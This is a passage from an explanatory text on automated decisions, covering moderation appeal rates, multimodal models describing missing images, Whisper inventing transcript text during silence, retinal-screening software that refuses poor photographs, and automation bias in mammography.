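Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that about one in ten of the posts the company removed had not broken its rules. More than 90% of removals were correct on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives similar figures for the following quarter, except for a brief period when a bug more than doubled the number of wrongful removals. Meta calculates these rates by having people label a sample of its decisions. Its *Precision metric* acknowledges that the labellers sometimes make mistakes and that the sample does not cover every kind of enforcement. A labeller who saw a photograph like Mark's without knowing its history might well label the removal correct.

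Appeals produce much higher figures. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) counts decisions that users challenged through the platforms' own complaint systems. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* calculates a more recent rate from the platforms' reports. Users in the EU can also take disputes to independent bodies, and Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) gives the results from one of them.

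| What users challenged | Period | Decided | In the user's favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| All decisions, within the platform (European Commission) | First two years of the law | 165 million | 30% |
| All decisions, within the platform (Maynard) | July–December 2025 | 45.3 million | 39.1% |
| Removed posts, independent review (Appeals Centre Europe) | April 2025–March 2026 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Suspended accounts, independent review (Appeals Centre Europe) | April 2025–March 2026 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
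| Posts left online, independent review (Appeals Centre Europe) | April 2025–March 2026 | Over 2,100 | 63% |

The table's independent reviews are those in which the centre saw the content. The highest rate is for posts that platforms had left online after someone reported them, so the platforms were also missing many posts they should have removed.

None of these percentages is an error rate for moderation as a whole, because people appeal more often when they think they are right. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly, which is roughly Meta's own estimate. If half of the wronged users appeal and 5% of the others do, the platform receives 95 appeals. A perfect reviewer would reverse 50 of them, or 53%, although only 10% of the removals were wrong. Real reviewers also make mistakes, and every wrongly rejected appeal, such as Mark's, counts as a correct decision in the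 reversal rate.

The rates also vary widely between platforms. By Maynard's count, TikTok reversed 46.2% of its decisions and YouTube 9.6%. YouTube may make fewer mistakes, attract weaker complaints or be less willing to admit an error, but we cannot tell which from the percentage.

The reversal rates also do not separate automated decisions from human ones. Automated systems make most removals on some platforms. Drecksler (2026), in *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*, reports that 94.1% of about 104 million TikTok removals in the first half of 2026 were automated, with no human review. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, found problems with the consistency and completeness of the data from all eight platforms they examined. They also cite earlier research in which Facebook, Instagram and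 X reported heavy use of fully automated moderation in one official source but not in another.

Maynard also reports that 85.5% of the disputes decided by independent bodies went against the platform. This is probably due more to missing evidence than to bad decisions by the platforms. At Appeals Centre Europe, 88% of decisions favoured the user, but in most of these the platform had failed to supply the content and lost by default. When the centre's staff could see the content, 59% of decisions favoured the user.

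Disputes about suspended accounts are the hardest to review. Appeals Centre Europe accepted more than 5,000 of them, but platforms supplied the content in fewer than 150. A default win does little for the user, because the centre's decisions are not binding. The European Commission has also preliminarily found that Meta's own appeals system does not comply with the law, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. A parent in Mark's position could not take the accusation to Appeals Centre Europe, because it does not accept disputes about child sexual abuse material.

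## Models that fill in what is missing: absent scans and silent audio

In the cases so far, the software received some input, even if it was only a bad picture or a two-word greeting. Sometimes it receives nothing, because an upload fails, a program drops an attachment, or a patient stops talking while the recorder runs. The tree app in the first section had no way to report a missing picture, because all its possible answers were trees. A language model could write that there is no image, and a transcription program could leave the page blank, but in tests both have often produced ordinary-looking output instead.

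### Two hundred questions about absent pictures

In March 2026 a team at Stanford University published *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that accept both pictures and text. The team wrote 200 questions about pictures, such as what type of fracture is visible in a chest X-ray, and sent them to the models without the pictures or any mention that they were missing. The questions covered 20 categories, from brain scans to number plates. GPT-5 then checked whether each reply pointed out the missing picture or expressed any doubt. A reply that did neither counted as a "mirage".

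The models included versions of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, they confidently described the missing images more than 60% of the time. University of Virginia teaching notes on the study list rates of 90.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 86% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 81% for GPT-5.1. When the researchers added a common instruction to base all statements on the visual evidence, the rate reached 90% to 100% for most models.

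The replies were detailed. GPT-5 wrote a chest X-ray report in the standard format and found nothing acutely wrong. Gemini 3 Pro reported a large stroke on the left side of a brain. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle.

The companies' chat apps detected the missing picture more often than their programming interfaces did. But the apps did about as badly as the interfaces once the message contained the line "Number of attachments: 1". Hospital software could easily add a line like that automatically and still send it after losing the scan.

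Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image without supplying any image, 200 times for each kind. "Normal" and "no diagnosis" were among the most frequent answers, but diseases together outnumbered them. The model often named heart attacks, melanoma and other cancers. They told the model that an image was attached and asked for a "final diagnosis", which may have encouraged it to name a disease. An invented disease would probably lead to another test, which could expose the mistake. GPT-5's invented finding of a healthy chest could be more dangerous, because it may not lead to any further checks.

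### How a question gives away its answer

A question about a picture usually contains information about what the picture shows. If someone asks which fracture is visible on a chest X-ray, the question implies that there is a fracture, and the bones in a chest X-ray are mostly ribs, so "a rib fracture" is a good guess even for someone who hasn't seen the X-ray.

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, show why training does little to discourage such answers. Training penalises a model for giving a low probability to the right answer. The best model that ignores the picture has a higher average penalty than the best model that uses it, and the difference is

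$$H(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) - H(\text{answer} \mid \text{question, picture})$$

where *H* measures the uncertainty that remains, in bits. Suppose that the answer to the fracture question is a rib in 90% of the training examples and a collarbone in 10%, and that the picture always settles it. A model that knows nothing and spreads its probability evenly over eight bones has an average penalty of 3 bits. If it learns the 90% pattern from the text alone, the penalty falls to 0.47 bits. Reading the X-rays can remove only those last 0.47 bits, so language patterns provide 84% of the possible improvement.

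Training examples also normally come with the right picture, so nothing teaches the model what to do without one. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that it then behaves as if it were averaging over the pictures that usually accompany the question:

$$p(\text{answer} \mid \text{question, no picture}) \approx \sum_{v} p(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}, v)\; \hat{p}(v \mid \text{question})$$

Here *v* stands for each possible picture and *p̂* for how likely that picture is, based on the training data. The paper does not prove this assumption about the models, but it would explain why they lean towards disease. People tend to publish and ask about medical images that show something abnormal, so moles in a training collection are typically more worrying than those on patients.

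The Stanford team trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions from a chest X-ray benchmark (a standard test for comparing models), with the images removed. On questions held back from training, it beat all the large models, which had the X-rays, and scored more than 10% higher than radiologists on average. It had learned patterns in how the benchmark's questions and wrong answers were written, which would not help a patient.

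### How much of a benchmark score survives without pictures

Four large models answered the questions in six benchmarks with and without the images. Without the images, they kept 70% to 80% of their scores on average, and the medical benchmarks were among the easiest to answer.

Part of the score a model keeps without the pictures comes from lucky guesses. Random guessing gets about half of yes-or-no questions right, so a model that scores 70% with the pictures would keep about 71% of that score by guessing without them. The table uses counts from Asadi and colleagues for three multiple-choice benchmarks. Its last column compares the scores with and without pictures after subtracting the score expected from random guessing from each.

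| Model | Benchmark | Random guessing | Without pictures | With pictures | Share of score kept | Share kept above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | MicroVQA (microscopy) | 20% | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% | 57% |
| GPT-5.1 | MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 20% | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% | 52% |
| GPT-5.1 | MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 25% | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% | 45% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | MicroVQA (microscopy) | 20% | 32.1% | 68.8% | 47% | 25% |
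| Gemini 3 Pro | MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 20% | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 25% | 44.6% | 81.0% | 55% | 35% |

With this correction, the models kept between a quarter and a little over half of their scores, which is still a lot for tests of vision. The paper also states that every model's score without pictures was larger than the gain from adding them, but by these counts that is not true of Gemini 3 Pro on the two medical and scientific benchmarks. On microscopy, it scored 32.1% without pictures and gained another 36.7 points with them.

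As a remedy, the team removed every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the picture. This left about a quarter of each benchmark, and the models' ranking changed on two of the three benchmarks. Three models guessing at random among five options would remove 49% of the questions by luck alone (1 − 0.8³). Ahmed and colleagues applied a similar rule with five models and found that, without the picture, no more multiple-choice questions were answered correctly than random guessing would produce. On open-ended questions, where luck helps little, at least one of the five models was right without the picture 17.5% of the time.

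The Stanford team then told GPT-5.1 that the picture was missing and asked for its best guess. Its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks in the table. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23 subjects when told to guess, better in five and equally well in two. The team concludes that a model that proceeds as if it had the picture draws on patterns it does not use when told to guess. That may be right, but the new prompt also asked the model to write down its reasons, so the two prompts differed in more than one way.

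Benchmark designers often look for questions that don't need the picture by asking a model to guess the answers without it. If being asked to guess lowers the model's accuracy, they will leave too many of those questions in. A hospital that relies on the benchmark may then overestimate how well the model reads scans.

### Later models and training to decline

Newer models have since replaced those behind the Stanford rates. In a somewhat later test, Ahmed and colleagues gave five models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 4,751 questions without the pictures. On average, the models answered 86% of the microscopy questions, 48% of those about chest X-rays and 33% of those about text in photographs. Many of the microscopy questions were multiple choice, which makes them easy to answer without the picture. The averages are hard to interpret because 79% of GPT-5.5's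 replies were empty and the researchers had capped the length of replies. The researchers call the test exploratory, and it doesn't show how the strongest models behave now.

Their main experiment is more informative about remedies. They retrained ten freely available models on questions paired with the right picture, a black picture, a wrong picture of the same kind (such as a different chest X-ray) and a wrong picture of another kind. The correct reply to the last three was to decline to answer. The table gives results for one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over four training runs.

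| Picture supplied | What the researchers counted | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Answered as if the picture were right | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong, of another kind | Answered as if the picture were right | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong, of the same kind | Answered as if the picture were right | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Right | Failed to answer | 2.6% | 14.8% |

The retrained model almost always detected a black picture but still answered about the wrong scan in a quarter of cases. It also refused more questions that it should have answered. In one run of another model, the rate of such refusals reached 44.3%.

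Blurring the correct picture also raised the refusal rate, from 29% to 63% in one test. So learning to decline when the picture is missing seems to carry over partly to degraded pictures, although some of those refusals may have been unnecessary.

Ordinary retraining, which used only questions with the right picture, had the opposite effect. It raised the share of unsupported answers to black and wrong pictures from 44.7% to 96.4%. A hospital that adapts a model to its own complete, correctly filed scans could therefore make the model less likely to detect a missing one.

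### Sentences nobody spoke

Speech transcription has a similar problem, and hospitals and companies were already using transcription widely when researchers measured the problem. In April and May 2023, researchers ran 13,140 short recordings through Whisper, a transcription model that OpenAI had released in September 2022 (*Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024). The recordings came from interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke.

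Whisper added invented text to 187 of the recordings, or 1.4%. In one, a speaker talks about a boy who was going to take an umbrella, and Whisper added that he "killed a number of people". The researchers found the inventions by transcribing everything twice and looking for passages that changed. When a speaker mentioned bread and peanut butter, Whisper added a line about a mixing bowl to one transcript and a line about egg wash to the other. This method misses inventions that are the same both times, so the true rate was probably higher.

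The researchers judged 38% of the transcripts with invented text to be harmful. Half of these contained violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes. Others contained made-up names, relationships or illnesses. The 38% also includes transcripts with phrases like "Thank you for watching!", which are less alarming in most settings.

Transcripts contained invented text for 1.7% of the recordings of people with aphasia and 1.2% of the others. Pauses may explain some of the gap, since 41% of the audio from people with aphasia contained no detectable voice, compared with 15% for the others. But among people with aphasia, recordings with invented text were 42.4% silence and those without were 40.6%, so pauses cannot explain the whole gap.

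*Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by much of the same team, provides stronger evidence. In transcripts from October 2023, invented text was considerably more likely when a larger share of the recording was silent, even after adjusting for aphasia and other characteristics. The researchers confirmed 56 cases of invented text, 53 of them from people with aphasia. When they edited some recordings, for instance by adding a few seconds of silence, Whisper invented text 85 times for people with aphasia and 65 times for those without it.

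OpenAI has improved Whisper. When Koenecke and colleagues repeated the test in December 2023, only 12 of the 187 recordings still produced invented text. They found none in five competing services and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time. The comparison was somewhat unfair, as they had selected those recordings because Whisper had failed on them. But Mei and colleagues, who did not select recordings this way, also found no invented text in the other five services.

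More recent research has found the problem in other companies' models. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a study of whispered speech, tested four of them on recordings of noise for which the correct transcript was empty, and they produced text for 25% to 36% of the files. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) reports that Whisper still does this. It adds that developers have trained other transcription models on Whisper's output and may have passed the fault on to them.

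### Why silence turns into text

Whisper writes a transcript one piece of a word at a time, much like the translation system that turned "good morning" into a threat. At each step it uses both the audio and the words it has already written. A simplified way to separate the two influences is

$$p(\text{text} \mid \text{audio}) \propto p(\text{text}) \times p(\text{audio} \mid \text{text})$$

A speech model's transcript depends on how plausible the text is as language and how well it fits the sound. When someone speaks clearly, the sound rules out nearly everything except the words they said. A pause should rule out everything except an empty transcript, because spoken words would have made a sound. If the model has not learned this well, the sound barely helps it distinguish between texts during a pause, and the transcript depends mostly on what is plausible as language. For example, if the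 pause follows a sentence about bread and butter, the model may output a recipe.

The training data may have made this worse. Whisper learned from 680,000 hours of audio with matching text. If some of that text came from video captions, it would have included phrases that nobody spoke, such as a thank-you to viewers over closing music. Whisper would then have learned to produce those phrases for audio without speech. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites an earlier finding that one version of Whisper produced text for 40.3% of recordings without speech, often phrases from subtitles.

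Once the model writes an invented word, that word also influences the next one, so a single mistake can grow into a fluent sentence. Such a sentence is harder to spot than a misheard word. A reader who sees "orchestra violence" will work out that the speaker said "violins", but an invented sentence contains no such clue.

### Transcripts in clinics

In October 2024 the Associated Press published an investigation by Burke and Schellmann (2024), *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things*. A company called Nabla had built a tool on Whisper that transcribes and summarises conversations between doctors and patients. More than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using it, and Nabla estimated that it had processed 7 million visits. OpenAI had warned against using Whisper in "high-risk domains". Nabla's tool erased the original audio, citing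 "data safety reasons", so nobody could check a transcript against the recording.

A researcher told Burke and Schellmann that he had found invented text in eight out of ten transcripts of public meetings. This is compatible with a rate of 1.4%, because the recordings in the aphasia study lasted only about ten seconds on average. A 15-minute conversation contains 90 such stretches. If each had a 1.4% chance of invented text, the chance of at least one invention would be

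$$1 - 0.986^{90} \approx 0.72$$

Even if a developer removed 99% of the inventions, about one conversation in 80 would still contain one. At that rate, nearly 90,000 of the 7 million visits would be affected. These figures are only illustrative, because clinic visits differ from research interviews and Nabla had changed the model.

Nabla (2024) replied that it had trained its own version of Whisper on 7,000 hours of medical conversations, partly to suppress invented text. The transcript does not go directly into the patient's record. A language model splits the visit summary into separate facts and checks each against the transcript and other information about the patient. The clinician then reviews the note soon after the visit. Nabla also reported that its model produced no invented text on the 187 recordings that had caused trouble for Whisper. This is encouraging, but the company ran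 the test itself, and the recordings were not of medical visits.

The automatic check can miss errors that are already in the transcript. If the transcript contains an invented drug, a summary that mentions the drug will agree with it. The other patient information might reveal the mistake.

The clinician is a better safeguard because she was in the room and remembers the conversation. Google's moderators had no such evidence independent of the software when they looked at Mark's photographs. But she may not remember every symptom and dose after a full day of appointments, and an invented sentence can sound like something a patient would say. Nabla wrote that users had never reported invented text as a significant problem, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because users can only report what they notice.

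Burke and Schellmann document that clinicians used the tool in millions of visits, but they report no case of a clinician acting on an invented sentence. They note that the effects are hard to study because medical visits are confidential. The Stanford team tested models without any doctors or patients. A wrong prescription based on an invented drug and an urgent referral based on a scan that never arrived are plausible risks, but neither investigation found a case of either.

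### Checking that the input exists

Before the model receives the question, ordinary software can check that an image file arrived, that it opens and that its pixels are not all nearly the same. The software has to examine the file itself, because a line such as "Number of attachments: 1" may be wrong. Medical image files usually record the patient's identity and the type of scan, so the software can also compare these with the request. This would catch many of the mix-ups between similar scans that Ahmed and colleagues could not eliminate by training their model.

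Relying on the model to check whether the picture supports an answer is less effective. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B was told to decline if it did not, the model still gave unsupported answers for 7% of black or wrong pictures and refused 38% of questions with the right picture. A stricter instruction to first judge whether the picture was suitable reduced unsupported answers to 0.8% but raised refusals with the right picture to 71%.

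Several research groups have built detectors. *Detect Before You Leap* (2026) looks for blank and unrelated pictures, and *Mirage Probes* (2026) checks the model's internal activity for signs that it is answering without using the picture. The Stanford team recommends asking the same question with and without the picture and comparing the replies. If they match, the picture may have contributed nothing. The replies may also match because the correct answer was easy to predict, so a match is a reason to check the answer but doesn't prove it wrong.

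A speech detector can find the parts of an audio recording that contain a voice and pass only those to the transcription model. Koenecke and colleagues used two such detectors to measure pauses. The main risk is that a detector will discard a faint voice, which could harm some of the patients most exposed to invented text. A clinic could instead transcribe everything and highlight any sentence that appears where the detector found no voice. Transcribing twice and highlighting the differences would catch other inventions but would require more computing.

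Changing the transcription model also helps. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports that a modified version produces over 80% less invented text on recordings without speech and transcribes speech just as accurately. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, adjusted the model's internal values. This reduced the share of their test recordings that produced invented text from 86.9% to 27.3%, so a speech detector is still needed.

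All these measures will miss some invented text, and only the recording can settle what a patient said. Nabla argues that storing every conversation by default would create more ethical and privacy problems than it would solve. It lets clinicians save the audio of individual visits if the patient consents and their employer allows it, but they have to decide before anyone knows that the transcript is wrong. With patients' consent, a clinic could instead keep every recording for a few weeks before deleting it. During that time, clinicians could replay a highlighted sentence before signing the note, and a patient who found an unfamiliar drug in her record could challenge it.

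## Retinal screening in Thailand: a system that refuses poor images

Ordinary software can check that a picture has arrived, but not whether it is good enough for a diagnosis. If a system also judges quality, some patients will leave without an answer. Google tested such a system in Thailand, in the clearest field study so far of a medical AI that refuses poor images. The software looks for diabetic retinopathy, which is damage from diabetes to the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. The disease can cause blindness, and people often notice nothing until the damage is advanced, so health services regularly photograph the retinas of people with diabetes.

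### Screening with and without the software

Thailand had around 4.5 million people with diabetes and about 200 retinal specialists, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Staff in the national screening programme take one photograph of each eye without drops to widen the pupil, according to *Longitudinal Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy in a Nationwide Screening Program*.

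At the clinics described in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020), a nurse then looked at the picture and sent it to an eye doctor, who usually worked elsewhere. Nurses emailed pictures that looked normal in batches covering several weeks, and the results typically took another week or two. Most nurses felt able to spot retinopathy but not to say how severe it was.

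Google's software could in principle return a result in under ten minutes. It checks the quality of each picture and labels any that fall below a threshold "ungradable" instead of giving a diagnosis. The earliest signs of retinopathy are tiny bulges and spots of blood, which may cover only a few pixels. Blur can remove them and leave what looks like a healthy retina, so software that graded blurred pictures anyway would tend to miss the disease.

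### More than a fifth of the pictures

Over eight months, Beede and colleagues visited eleven clinics, watched nurses screen patients and interviewed the nurses. According to MIT Technology Review, the software rejected more than a fifth of the images. Its developers had trained it on high-quality scans, while the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor lighting. Bright rooms also cause problems. Without drops, the pupil widens only in the dark, and a narrow pupil lets in too little of the camera's flash, which leaves parts of the picture black.

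Refusals probably affected a larger share of patients than of pictures, because each patient has two eyes. If one picture in five fails, and one eye's result has no bearing on the other's, the share of patients with at least one refused picture is

$$1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$$

The two pictures will often fail together because the patient, room and nurse are the same, so the true share would lie between 20% and 36%.

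Patients whose pictures failed had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Nurses were frustrated, especially when they thought a refused picture showed a healthy eye, and they sometimes spent time retaking or editing pictures. Editing is riskier than retaking, because brightening a dark picture might get it past the quality check without restoring detail the camera never recorded. Each new attempt also meant another upload, and several clinics had slow internet. One nurse said patients had been waiting since six in the morning and the clinic had screened only ten in the first two hours.

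Beede and colleagues report that some nurses discouraged patients from joining the study because they feared it would cause unnecessary hardship. Those patients could presumably still have their pictures read the old way, but they lost the chance of a quick result, even if the software would have accepted their pictures.

Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* explains that the company then changed the study's rules. Instead of referring these patients automatically, the study had eye specialists review each refused picture alongside the patient's medical records. The software thus went from abstaining to deferring to specialists who had information it lacked.

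### Referrals in the larger trial

The fieldwork ran alongside a larger trial, apparently the one reported in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022). That trial covered 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites. The software's accuracy for sight-threatening disease was 94.7%, compared with 93.5% for the regional specialists who checked every picture as a precaution. The software detected 91.4% of the patients with such disease and the specialists detected 84.8%, with about the same rate of false alarms.

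The trial referred 2,412 patients, or 31.5%, for retinopathy, swelling at the centre of the retina (macular oedema), unreadable pictures or poor eyesight. The published summary gives only the total for all four reasons, so the share due to unreadable pictures is unknown. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* (2026) reports that the software rejected between 8% and 39% of images in this trial, presumably depending on the clinic. If 8% of patients had been referred for that reason alone, they would make up about a quarter of the referrals (8 / 31.5). However, the new rule should have prevented many referrals for unreadable pictures.

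A smaller Australian trial of different software did report the reasons for referral separately. Scheetz, Koca and colleagues (2021), in *Real-world artificial intelligence-based opportunistic screening for diabetic retinopathy*, screened 236 people and referred 28 for newly found problems. Of the 28, ten had retinopathy that needed a specialist and nine had unreadable images.

The reported accuracy of such a system also depends on how researchers treat unreadable pictures. Scheetz and colleagues left 33 people out of their main analysis because human graders lacked a usable picture of at least one eye. Among the rest, the software detected 96.9% of those who needed a referral. In the worst case, if every missing or unreadable picture was of a diseased eye, the figure would have been 85.9%. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* (2025)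 cites an earlier review in which about 31 studies excluded unreadable images from their results. Excluding these images can make a system look more accurate simply because it refuses more of the difficult pictures.

### Unreadable pictures in routine use

MDedge's *Study of AI for Retina Disease Finds Many Unusable Images* reports that 42.5% of pictures taken in primary care were unreadable in a Temple University study in Philadelphia, compared with 14.5% in specialist clinics. Madelyn Class, a medical student, led the study, and the researchers presented it at an eye research conference in 2024. A trained eye photographer took the pictures in the specialist clinics, while medical assistants took them at the nine primary care sites. Some of the assistants' pictures showed an eyelid or the curtains on the wall. The assistants had all been trained on the camera, so Class suspects that some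 were rushed, out of practice or no longer interested.

A picture of a curtain is the easiest case for a quality check, because any diagnosis from it would be meaningless and the assistant can immediately take another picture. The patients at the specialist clinics were also more likely to have retinopathy (24% against 13%), so the two groups differed in more than who took the pictures.

Further training and monitoring seem to help. *Targeted Interventions Lead to Quality Improvement in Year 2* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a Stanford programme in northern California where the share of readable pictures rose from 62.3% in the first year to 71.2% in the second, alongside staff training and reports on camera use. Nearly three in ten pictures were still unreadable in the second year.

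Much lower rates are possible. *Evaluation of the degree of agreement in the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy* (2025) found only 4 unreadable pictures out of 1,996, all because of cataracts, which cloud the lens of the eye. The staff used one camera and kept the lighting the same throughout. The software was also different and may have had a more lenient quality check, so the camera and lighting may not explain the whole difference.

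Google has since licensed its software to partners in India and Thailand, who aim to provide 6 million free screenings over ten years, according to Google's *How AI is making eyesight-saving care more accessible in resource-constrained settings*. In a study of 4,537 patients at 45 Indian sites, the software could not grade 20.9% of the pictures for retinopathy. At that rate, it would be unable to grade more than 1.2 million of the 6 million screenings.

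### Who sets the quality threshold

The Indian study, *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (2025), also had specialist graders assess the same pictures. They found 596 unreadable for retinopathy, while the software refused 947. Even if the software refused all 596, the specialists could read 351 of the pictures it refused, more than a third. This supports the Thai nurses who thought that some of their refused pictures were good enough. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence for Diabetic Retinopathy* (2025) describes a wider gap in another study, where the software found 36% of images unreadable and an ophthalmologist 16%.

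Other software refuses too few images. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025) tested a system at an Indian health centre. The system refused only 4 of 686 eyes, all among the 50 that human graders found unreadable, and gave results for the other 46. A clinic that chose the software with the lowest refusal rate might pick this one. In the Australian trial, too, the software found no retinopathy needing referral in 7 of the 33 people whom human graders could not fully assess.

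Developers normally choose the threshold, but the best setting depends partly on the clinic. As with flagged photographs, it should reflect how bad each of the two possible mistakes is, and an unnecessary trip to a specialist is worse for patients who live far away. If, for example, missing the disease is 200 times as bad as a short trip, the software should refuse any picture for which an all-clear has more than a 0.5% chance (1 in 200) of being wrong. For patients who live a day's journey from the specialist, the trip might be four times as bad, which would raise the limit to 2%. A single threshold for all clinics will therefore be too strict for some or too lenient for others. Easier ways of handling a refusal, such as having a specialist look at the picture remotely, would make a strict threshold less of a burden everywhere.

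### What happens after a refusal

A nurse can first retake the photograph in a darker room. If the pupils are still too small, drops will widen them. In *Diabetic Retinopathy Telemedicine Outcomes With Artificial Intelligence-Based Image Analysis*, a review of 1,052 patients at one American institution, staff gave drops after the software refused an image, then took new photographs and ran the software again. But drops do little for a cataract, and they blur the patient's vision for several hours.

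Two older studies suggest what doctors would find if they examined everyone with an unreadable picture. *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland* (2012) followed 3,567 people whose first pictures were unreadable. At their next screening, 61.6% had no retinopathy, 10.0% had some and 28.4% had unreadable pictures again. *Prevalence of diabetic retinopathy and diabetic macular edema* (2018) describes an American programme that checked the records of 799 patients who had a full eye examination within a year of an unreadable picture. Roughly 3% to 6% were diagnosed with sight-threatening disease, depending on how many patients had more than one of the diagnoses. This was not substantially more than among other patients.

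These results make automatic referral look wasteful, since most of the people who travel will be healthy. But even a 3% risk is too high to treat a refusal as an all-clear. Having a specialist review the picture and the records first, as under Google's amended rules, seems a sensible compromise if a specialist has time. Thailand began using the software because it had too few specialists, and a high refusal rate returns part of the work to them.

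A referral also helps only if the patient sees the specialist. Scheetz and colleagues could reach only 15 of their 28 referred patients by telephone three months later, and nine of those 15 had seen one.

### Cataracts, small pupils and partial answers

When a system refuses poor images, older people are more likely to miss out on a quick result, because pupils tend to shrink and lenses tend to cloud with age. In the Australian trial, small pupils explained 21 of the 33 cases with missing or unreadable pictures, and cataracts explained another seven. These patients had a median age of 65, compared with 56 for the rest, and had typically had diabetes for 20 years rather than 13. The Scottish patients with unreadable pictures were 72 on average.

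Lowering the threshold for them would not solve this, because their pictures contain less information. At the Indian health centre, 21 of the 50 eyes that human graders found unreadable had cataracts, and the software gave a result for all 21. A clinic can do more by offering drops early to older patients and by reporting refusal rates by age. For someone with a cataract, the trip to an eye doctor may be worthwhile anyway, since surgery can often restore clear sight.

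A partly readable picture can also be useful. If half of it is black and the other half shows obvious bleeding, the patient needs a specialist whatever the dark half contains. An absence of bleeding in the visible half is much less informative, so software should not treat it as an all-clear. In *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System*, one picture showing disease that needed a referral was enough to refer the eye, even if others were unreadable. Software could apply the same rule within a single picture and report "bleeding visible, centre unreadable", so that the specialist sees that patient sooner.

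### A poor picture or an uncertain diagnosis

Software can also refuse an image because its confidence in the diagnosis is low, regardless of image quality. The two methods catch different problems, as these invented examples show.

| Picture | Fixed quality check | Confidence in the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp, healthy retina | Accepts | High |
| Sharp, on the border between two grades of disease | Accepts | Low |
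| Half black, obvious bleeding in the rest | Refuses | High, and correct |
| Blurred, small spots of blood no longer visible | Refuses | Possibly high, for "no disease" |

Blurred pictures are the strongest reason for a separate quality check. The software may rate the retina in a blurred picture as healthy with high confidence, even if it is well calibrated on clean pictures. A quality check avoids this problem because it tests only whether the retina is clear enough to see.

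A quality check also gives staff something to act on. A nurse who sees "too dark" knows to darken the room or widen the patient's pupils, but she would not know what to do about "55% sure". A quality check cannot help when a sharp picture falls on the border between two grades. A second photograph would probably look the same, so the patient needs a second opinion. Deferral by confidence, which the next section examines in breast screening, is meant for such cases.

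## Breast screening: letting the model decide only when it is sure

Breast screening programmes take breast X-rays, called mammograms, of women without symptoms to look for cancer. A small tumour can look like ordinary tissue even in a sharp mammogram, so a quality check like the one in Thailand would accept many of the scans that are hardest to read. In many European programmes two radiologists read every scan, although fewer than one woman in a hundred has cancer. Software could help by showing the radiologists an assessment of each scan, but a wrong assessment can make them much less accurate.

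### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

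| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the researchers simulated the AI system. The figures therefore describe how radiologists react to advice they believe comes from AI, and may not apply to any real product. The two columns also cover different mammograms, and the radiologists might have misjudged some of the twelve without any suggestion.

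A smaller experiment with a commercial product, published in July 2026, did compare the same scans with and without AI. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers examined 60 selected cases unaided and then, six weeks later, with the product's marks on suspicious areas. In the 14 cases where the product failed to mark the cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the product. Eye tracking showed that they paid only slightly less visual attention to these scans when using it, so they may have seen some of the cancers and dismissed them because they were unmarked.

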